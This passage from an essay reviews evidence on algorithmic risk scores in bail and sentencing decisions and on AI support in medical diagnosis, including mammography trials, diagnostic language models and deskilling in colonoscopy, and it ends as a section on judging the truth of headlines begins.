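Practice with feedback may help too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that laypeople predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk score in an experiment that told them the right answer after each case, but did considerably worse in experiments without this feedback. They reasonably treat the good result as a poor guide to how judges perform, since judges rarely get such feedback, but it is a promising sign for training. A court could let judges practise on old cases with known outcomes, although these would include only people whom a judge had chosen to release.

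### What judges did with the scores

Kentucky has used a pretrial score since 1976. The 2011 version had twelve yes-or-no questions. Already having a case pending added the most points, seven. A score of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges saw only the risk level. In June 2011, a new law required them to consider that level and recommended release without cash bail for everyone at low or moderate risk.

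If judges had always complied, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its pre-law level within a couple of years. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without cash bail.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a much larger effect on bail itself. Cases with 13 points got the lenient recommendation and cases with 14 got none, so Albright compared how decisions on either side of the line changed after the law. A wider comparison of all low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones showed a 50% increase in decisions not to require cash bail. Some judges may have started looking at risk levels only because the law required it. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in such decisions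 near the line to the recommendation.

The two sets of results can be reconciled. Judges had previously waived cash bail in 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases, so a 50% increase is about 16 percentage points. But many defendants pay their bail and go home, and waiving it for them saves them money without changing the release rate.

Most judges already knew the risk level, but Albright argues that the recommendation still changed their decisions because it let them share the blame for lenient mistakes with the legislature. Such a mistake becomes public when a released defendant commits a crime, while no one can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In one test of this idea, Albright looked at people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could easily recognise as low-risk without a score. Decisions to waive cash bail still rose by about 15 points.

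So the recommendation worked partly as a nudge aimed at judges, and it improved their incentives more than their predictions.

Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing, where judges also have to consider punishment. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges responded to the score. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But longer terms for some offenders offset shorter terms for others, so overall incarceration stayed the same, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

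One reason was that young people get higher scores because they reoffend more, but judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy. Following the score strictly would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but with judges making the decisions, it rose by 4. Judges would also resist Jung and colleagues' checklist, because it gives almost as many points for being 18 as for missing court twice or more.

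### Which judges should overrule the score?

A judge may be right to overrule a risk score, because she may know something it leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city by comparing each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Because the release rates are equal, a judge doesn't do better or worse in this comparison just for being more lenient. She beats the algorithm only if she is better at predicting who will misbehave.

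About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides were mostly no better than random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

These high-performing judges resembled the others in experience and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to jail low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on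 release.

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which of these additional facts matter, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail, but they did not test this. Such training would teach judges to do something the score cannot, whereas judges who already have the score would gain little from learning its formula.

### Two randomised trials

The most rigorous evidence on giving judges a score comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where staff numbered cases in order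 of arrival and the case number determined whether the judge saw the PSA.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from this trial. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then misbehaved, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. A court can observe only the first kind.

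Randomisation solves the problem. Suppose each group has 100 people and judges release 75 of them. Of those 75, 60 behave well without the score and 62 with it. Let N be the number of people in each group who would behave well if released. N is unknown, but it is about the same in both groups because people were assigned at random. The number of well-behaved people who needlessly got cash bail is N − 60 without the score and N − 62 with it, so the score prevents 2 such errors whatever N is. It also prevents 2 of the errors that a court can see, because 13 released people misbehave instead of 15.

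In the real trial, there was no significant difference in either kind of error, or in the total. Judges agreed with the PSA a little more often when they saw it, but their overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

A second trial, in four counties in Utah, had a different starting point. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. Adding up the published counts from both trials gives these shares of all cases:

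| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA did not recommend release on recognizance | 36.5% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Judge did not release on recognizance | 25.2% | 25.6% | 81.7% | 76.4% |
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

Agreement between judges and the PSA rose by about 6 percentage points in both places. In Dane County, judges were more lenient than the PSA, and the shifts toward harsher and more lenient decisions cancelled out. Utah's judges were far harsher than the PSA, and seeing it made them release about 5 more people in every 100 on recognizance. With about 5,000 cases in each group, a difference that large would hardly ever arise by chance. Combining the rearrest rates in the paper gives about 16% rearrested within two years without the PSA and 17% with it, a gap that could easily be chance. A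 score's effect on a court evidently depends on how harsh the court was before.

These trials may underestimate the effect, because the same judges handled cases with and without the PSA. Judges who learned from the score could have applied what they learned to cases where they didn't see it. The Dane County researchers looked for such spillovers and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the test may have been too weak to detect them. They propose taking the algorithm away from some decision-makers partway through a trial and comparing them with others who never had it. That would show whether judges learn from a score or become worse at deciding without it.

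Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the PSA would have performed without judges in Dane County. The algorithm alone did not set bail for any group of defendants, so they calculated the best and worst results compatible with the data. For missed court dates and violent crime, the PSA made more errors than the judges even in the best case, mainly by recommending needless cash bail. A large language model used in place of the judge also did worse, but it dates from 2024 at the latest, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

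This can be consistent with the finding that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations used their own cut-off, which was harsher than the judges'. Most defendants there would have behaved well if released, so a harsher cut-off is bound to produce many needless demands for cash bail. The PSA might have done better with a more lenient cut-off.

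### Why the gains shrank

The large gains in the simulations came from replacing judges' decisions with a model's, but in practice judges could ignore the score and often did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a review of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

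It is less clear how much of the simulated gain was real. Stevenson and Doleac argue that researchers have counted deliberate mercy towards the young as bad prediction, which would exaggerate what a model could add. This is convincing for sentencing but less so for bail, where the law usually requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results when they analysed age groups separately. Mercy probably explains some of the shortfall, but probably not why most judges do badly when they overrule the score.

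The tools are also weaker than public debate about them suggests. In a review of six pretrial scores, the scores ranked someone who misbehaved as riskier than someone who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where the police look.

Even a perfect risk score would leave out part of what a judge needs to know. Imai and colleagues point out that it predicts what a defendant will do if released without conditions, but not whether cash bail would change that. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

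- people who would stay out of trouble either way;
- people whose new crime cash bail would prevent;
- people who would commit a crime only if the judge imposed cash bail, for instance (to add an example) because jail cost them their job;
- people who would commit a crime either way.

Cash bail helps only with defendants who would offend if released without it but not if released on bail. A judge cannot use a high risk score to tell these defendants from those who would offend either way, so a judge who follows the score may impose bail that achieves nothing.

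### Deciding by statute

Legislatures can limit judges' discretion further. Kentucky's law was a cautious attempt that formally made release the default, much as automatic enrolment does with pension saving. An employee who does nothing stays enrolled, but a judge has to issue an order in every case, so inertia does not favour release. Judges could also override the recommendation with little effort.

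Judges also have reasons to override a risk score's recommendation. In 29 states, voters elect trial judges, who tend to pass harsher sentences as an election approaches. Stevenson and Doleac doubt that risk scores can bring about reform unless judges face a real penalty for departing from the recommendations.

New Jersey adopted a risk score as part of a much broader bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the governor appoints judges there and both governors in office around that time supported reform. New Jersey differed from Kentucky in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the score contributed, but the contrast suggests that the rules and incentives around a score matter at least as much as its accuracy.

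Abolishing cash bail goes further. California passed a law in 2018 to replace it with a system based partly on risk scores, but voters rejected the law in a 2020 referendum before it took effect. Illinois ended cash bail in 2023. That prevents cases like Keith White's, in which someone stays in jail only for lack of money. Judges in Illinois still have to make predictions, because they can detain people whom they consider dangerous or likely to flee.

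A statute works best where almost everyone agrees about the right decision, such as for people with minor charges and no criminal record. Judges have little useful information to add in these cases, and a firm rule protects them from blame. A fixed rule for defendants with long records or serious charges would also bind the minority of judges who know when to depart from it.

### Fairness and due process

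A risk score can discriminate by race even if race is not one of its inputs. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* uses data from New York City to show that an algorithm with no information on race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Yet in Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, a model reduced racial disparities compared with the judges. These findings are compatible because an algorithm can discriminate less than judges do without being neutral.

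Letting judges correct the score does not reliably help either. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

Courts also have no single measure of fairness to aim at. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one group would miss court, and 20 of 100 in another. A score flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 60% of the flags are correct, and 60% of the people who would miss court are flagged. But the score wrongly flags 16 of the 60 people who would attend in the first group (27%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). When groups differ in how often people miss court, no imperfect score can equalise all of these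 measures. Someone has to choose between them, and a legislature can at least do so in public.

A risk score can also count against defendants who would return to court if they had help. Kentucky's checklist added two points for people without a verified local address where they had lived for a year. A site manager for the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that her homeless clients returned to court when her organisation helped them. A lift to the courthouse might help these defendants more than a better prediction would.

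Leaving these decisions to unaided judges still carries legal risk. *Judging Risk* recounts how a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas. The county's judges were supposed to consider each case individually, but their decisions were so arbitrary that the system violated the constitutional right to due process.

Letting the best judges overrule the score while binding the rest to it, as Angelova and colleagues' results might suggest, would probably reduce misconduct. But whether a hearing could change the result would then depend on which judge a person got, even for people with identical records. Teaching all judges what the best ones look for would avoid this unfairness, if the skill can be taught.

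## Doctors, prompts and AI in medical diagnosis

A doctor who reads a scan makes a prediction, much as a bail judge does, but the doctor's prediction is easier to check. Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, whereas a cancer that a radiologist misses usually becomes apparent within a few years. Medical trials can therefore count missed cases as well as false alarms.

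### What a positive mammogram means

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a large Swedish trial. In its control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. They recalled 74% of the women with breast cancer for more tests (the *sensitivity*) and cleared 98.5% of the women without it (the *specificity*). The published rates imply that about 0.67% of the women had cancer, counting tumours found at screening or before the next round. If one of these women is recalled, how likely is she to have cancer?

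In percentages, the answer comes from Bayes' rule:

chance of cancer after a recall = (0.0067 × 0.74) / (0.0067 × 0.74 + 0.9933 × 0.015) = 0.25

The share of all women who both have cancer and get a letter is 0.0067 × 0.74, and the share who get a letter but don't have cancer is 0.9933 × 0.015. As in the sepsis example, many people neglect the base rate and give an answer close to the sensitivity.

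*Natural frequencies* express the same facts as counts of people from a single group:

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 50 | 17 | 67 |
| No cancer | 149 | 9,784 | 9,933 |
| Total | 199 | 9,801 | 10,000 |

The woman is one of the 199 who got a letter, and 50 of them have cancer, so her chance is 25%. These counts are easier to use because they already reflect how rare the disease is. Counts such as "74 of 100 women with cancer" and "15 of 1,000 women without it" lack this advantage because they leave out how many women have cancer, so the reader has to factor that in.

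Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) wrote the computerised tutorial mentioned earlier, whose effects had not faded after 15 weeks. One version taught students to put percentages into Bayes' rule, and another taught them to draw a tree. Students drawing a tree started with a round number of patients, such as 100, split them into sick and healthy, and split each branch by test result. They then divided the number of sick patients with a positive result by the total number with a positive result. Herzog and Hertwig report that the training took under two hours. Both versions helped students about equally with new kinds of problem, but those who learned to draw trees improved more right after training and forgot less.

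Presenting the counts without training people has a smaller effect. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined 35 articles and found that about 4% of people solved such problems when given percentages and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, about three quarters of people got the wrong answer. Pictures and shorter wording helped with both formats.

A hospital could avoid the problem by printing "25 of every 100 women with this result have cancer" on the letter. For routine screening, that is probably better than teaching every doctor to draw trees. But the printed figure would be wrong for a group of patients with a different cancer rate. In a hypothetical clinic where 5% of women have cancer, or 500 in every 10,000, the same radiologists would recall 370 of those 500 and about 143 of the other 9,500. A recalled woman would then have a 72% chance of having cancer.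 A doctor who can draw the tree would see this, but one who had only read the letters might not.

### Three questions about chest pain

A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the process with a decision. The best-known medical example comes from a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit, crowding it with people who didn't need it. Green and Mehr (1997) first gave the doctors a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator. Their decisions improved, and stayed better when the researchers took the chart away. The doctors could hardly have memorised 50 probabilities, so they had evidently learned which facts to look at.

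Green and Mehr then put those facts into a tree:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the *ST segment*, the part of the trace just after each main spike? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, an ordinary bed will do.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of a few other warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, send them to the unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

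The tree caught more of the heart attacks than the doctors had and sent fewer patients without heart attacks to the unit. It also did better than the chart. Jung and colleagues later got the same result with their two-fact rule for bail, but they tested it on 165,000 cases, while the tree was tested on fewer than 100 patients. Doctors also now have blood tests that detect heart damage directly, so the tree is more useful as a demonstration than as a guide to treatment.

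A checklist can serve a similar purpose when no single sign is decisive. Herzog and Hertwig describe one that predicts a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days if at least three of six facts apply, such as a stay of eight days or longer. It was wrong 34% of the time, which is high, but two more complicated statistical models had similar error rates of 33% and 37%.

### Defaults and alerts in the patient's record

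Doctors now order most tests and drugs on a screen, so hospitals can easily nudge them. Montoy and colleagues (2020) tested this in two Californian emergency departments by randomly setting the default number of opioid tablets on the prescribing screen to 5, 10, 15 or blank. Across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default led doctors to prescribe 0.19 more tablets. Lowering the default from 15 to 5 would therefore cut a typical prescription by about two tablets.

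That is a real effect for a change that costs almost nothing, but the doctors still overrode most of the difference. They had a view about what the patient in front of them needed. New employees enrolled in a pension often have no such view of what they need, which may be why defaults affect them so much more.

Alerts interrupt doctors and require a response. In a review of drug-safety alerts, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. This isn't necessarily bad, since many of the warnings were irrelevant. If 19 of every 20 alerts are false alarms, ignoring them is a reasonable habit, but a doctor with that habit can miss the real one.

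Even a correct alert may not help patients. Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested one for sudden kidney damage, which doctors often overlook, with 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. Within two weeks, 21.3% of the patients whose doctors got the alert had died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 20.9% of the others. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, since these hospitals were a small part of the trial, but harm from a pop-up message was unexpected. The alert gave doctors the diagnosis, but they still had to work out what to do, and sudden kidney damage has no single treatment.

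### Second reader, sorter or sole reader

A screening programme can delegate mammogram reading to AI in several ways. As a *second reader*, the AI replaces one of the two radiologists, and a human settles any disagreement. As a *sorter*, it scores every mammogram first, and the score determines how many radiologists read the image. As a *sole reader*, it decides without a radiologist.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million mammograms. The table compares each arrangement with standard reading, which meant two radiologists in most of the studies. The figures for the sole reader come from one Swedish study of 55,581 women.

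| Job of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | 2% fewer (range: 8% fewer to 5% more) | 12% more (10% fewer to 39% more) |
| Sorter | 2% more (2% fewer to 7% more) | 11% fewer (18% to 4% fewer) |
| Sole reader | 4.43 per 1,000, against 4.50 | 1.55%, against 2.93% |

Using AI as the second reader had no clear advantage in accuracy, though it looks like the cautious choice. It may also save less work than it seems to, because someone has to look again when the AI and the radiologist disagree. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* adds that reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds. Even halving this work had a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload in Norway, because they spend much of their time on other things.

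As the sole reader, the AI found almost as many cancers with about half the recalls. However, two radiologists also read every woman's images in that study, so nobody depended on the AI. Most of the other studies were simulations on old mammograms, which can't show how radiologists behave when they know the AI's score.

The MASAI trial tested AI support in breast cancer screening with nearly 106,000 women. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this screening method cut the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

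The main question was whether radiologists would miss more cancers if they read fewer images. The trial measured this by counting *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%, so the AI met their standard. The university's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" claims more than the result supports, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

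Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, which implies that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start, because the women were assigned at random. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers, then, would not have been found in that time without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, and finding those raises the sensitivity without helping her. It will take much longer to find out how many there were of each.

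AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish trial that gave the AI more authority. Under this approach, software cleared about two thirds of the mammograms by itself and radiologists read only the rest, although during the trial the women it cleared also had the usual double reading. The approach found 15% more cancers but also led to nearly 15% more recalls.

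The newest randomised result is about whom to examine further. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, describes a Swedish trial of 1,315 women whose mammograms were clear but whom an AI had rated as high-risk. Some got an additional MRI scan and the others did not. Over 27 months, doctors found a cancer late (between screenings, after it had grown beyond 15 mm or after it had spread to the lymph nodes) in 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other group. If the groups were of similar size, this is about 3 women against 17.

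This is good evidence that MRI helps the women this AI selects. It doesn't show that the AI selects better than a simpler method, because the AI selected every woman in the trial. The researchers compare their result, 19.4 interval cancers prevented per 1,000 women, with the 4.1 per 1,000 prevented in an earlier trial that selected women by breast density. The difference is large, but the trials took place in different populations. A direct test would use the AI to select one group and density to select another, with the same number of MRI scans for each.

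England is starting a much bigger trial of AI in breast screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says it should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Doctors with a language model, and the model alone

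A language model can suggest a diagnosis from a whole case history, whereas radiology software answers one question about one kind of image. In an early trial, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the others had only the normal sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

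These doctors had access to good advice but gained almost nothing from it. They may have distrusted the AI, or asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Everett and colleagues (2025) designed a system to avoid this. The doctor and the AI each wrote an assessment, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Among 70 clinicians, those who used the system scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if the clinician did, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%. Doctors evidently can get more out of an AI if the software makes them confront its reasoning, but they did not do better than the AI alone in either trial.

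The models in those trials are well behind the current ones. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
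|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors could look things up for the hard cases. This matters because the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that doctors without references got only 22% of those cases right. An earlier version of the comparison was easier to dismiss. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that this version barred 21 doctors from using search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and that they scored 19.9%.

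One fair objection is that generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist or a team, and the study included neither. This is less of a problem for the emergency cases, where the system still led by 33 points.

Simulated cases are useful because everyone faces the same patient, the right answer is known, and nobody gets hurt. Because the system had to request each piece of information, the study also tested whether it could choose what to look for, which a multiple-choice exam does not. The system reached its diagnoses with tests that would have cost an estimated half to a third as much.

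A simulated patient answers from a written record that a competent doctor has already put together, whereas real patients forget things, mention the important symptom last or describe it badly. Published cases also usually involve unusual illnesses, so someone who treats every headache as a possible brain tumour would do well on them and badly in general practice, where most headaches are harmless. To measure this problem, a study has to include many people who are not seriously ill and count the unnecessary tests and worry. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

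Researchers from Harvard and the same hospital had already compared a language model with doctors on the records of real emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model did better. It gives the example of a patient who got worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. The medical team suspected that the drug wasn't working, but the model correctly suggested that the patient's history of lupus had led to inflammation of the heart. Using real records partly answers the objection about tidy cases, though doctors and nurses had written those records.

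Strong evidence now shows that AI can diagnose better than a generalist from a written description. The case for letting it decide alone is weaker, mostly because few trials have tracked what happened to patients. The evidence on outcomes is much better in mammography, where the MASAI trial followed women for two years.

### When the advice is wrong

The usual safeguard is to have a doctor check the AI. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

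| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience clearly helped the radiologists resist the AI's wrong suggestions, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the AI was. A second reader who sees the first reader's answer isn't really giving an independent opinion. This is a reason to have the radiologist and the AI read separately, although that takes more time.

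Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients in written cases were struggling to breathe. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. On these figures, a hospital would need about four good models for every biased one to break even. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on made no significant difference, though it should have exposed the biased models, some of which relied on irrelevant features.

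An AI's explanations can even make diagnosis worse. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading explanations from an AI diagnosed less accurately than students who saw no explanation, and their confidence was no longer related to whether they were right.

It is less clear whether training helps. Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to check its output. All could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the advice on three of those cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for the others, so the course did not fully protect them from bad advice. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

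Seeing the machine make mistakes might work better than a lecture about them. Bahner and colleagues (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more carefully. A hospital could copy this by slipping known errors into practice cases and telling doctors afterwards which ones they missed. That would give them the outcome feedback they rarely get at work. However, a small experiment with a simulated plant is weak evidence that this would work on a ward.

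In a survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 97.1% of trainee doctors reported no formal teaching on AI, while 85.5% were already using it for clinical decisions or academic work.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Doctors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI can draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like one. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, such systems raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

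Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

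Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. It would be surprising if doctors with that much practice had lost a fifth of their skill in three months, when they still worked without AI on many days. Someone used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may search less actively when there are no boxes. If so, doctors might recover quickly, but that would not help the patients they had examined while searching less actively.

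The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. Nobody randomised the doctors, and there was no comparison group that never got the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, differences between patients and the season among the other possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who are more likely to have them. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both and still found a fall. They could adjust less well for the reason for each colonoscopy, which was missing from the records in 37% of cases.

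Another of their figures strengthens this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found without it in the earlier period. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The severity of what doctors missed also matters. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination in both periods. They found cancer in six patients before the change and eight after it.

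The main follow-up is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
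|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. Their combined detection rate was still higher afterwards than before, but only because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did a larger share of the last examinations. The gain disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The experienced doctors did not get significantly better or worse. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the benefit to last, but they concluded that the AI caused neither learning nor deskilling.

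The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish study. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is still consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian count also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra growths found with AI are tiny adenomas. Doctors could have become worse at spotting these without any change in either study's measure of serious growths. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, and three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

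Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their results don't mean doctors should avoid AI. A clinic that always has the software loses little if its doctors are worse without it. The lost skill matters when the system breaks down, when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it, or when the doctor is supposed to catch its mistakes. The last case is the most awkward, because doctors are usually kept involved to check the AI.

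It is also uncertain how much patients benefit from the extra detection. According to the same review of bowel cancer, AI leads doctors to remove more harmless polyps, and no randomised trial has yet shown that using AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

Switching the AI off on some days, as the Polish centres did, could become a safeguard. It keeps doctors in practice and lets the hospital see how well they work unaided. A hospital that did this permanently would have noticed a decline within months, whatever the cause, though patients on those days would go without the software's help.

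Doctors in training face a different risk. If the AI supplies a skill from their first day, they may never acquire it, which Tsim and colleagues call *never-skilling*. Pedersen and colleagues could not test for this because all their doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. A study would have to train some beginners with the AI and others without it, then test both groups without it. Researchers have already done this with students and programmers, whose tasks are easier to set up and whose mistakes don't hurt anyone.

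## Reminders, lessons and AI advice in judging what is true

Almost everyone decides several times a day whether to believe a headline or a post, usually within seconds and often without ever learning whether they were right. A platform can remind them to think about accuracy, a teacher can show them how to check a claim, or a chatbot can check it for them.

Reminders, lessons and AI advice can each make people more suspicious of everything, so researchers have to test them on true claims as well as false ones. Suppose someone sees 100 true headlines and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true and 40 of the false. After a lesson on fake news, she believes 60 of the true and 30 of the false. She believes fewer false headlines but also fewer true ones, so she still judges 130 of the 200 correctly.

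Signal detection theory separates this kind of general suspicion from *discrimination*, the ability to tell true from false:

d′ = z(share of true headlines believed) − z(share of false headlines believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes about 0.5. Her d′ is about 0.8 both before and after the lesson. If she had still believed 70 of the true headlines but only 30 of the false ones, her d′ would have risen to about 1.0.

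Suspicion leads to more mistakes when most claims are true. If 95 of every 100 headlines in her feed are true, the same lesson lowers the number she judges correctly from about 70 to about 61.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

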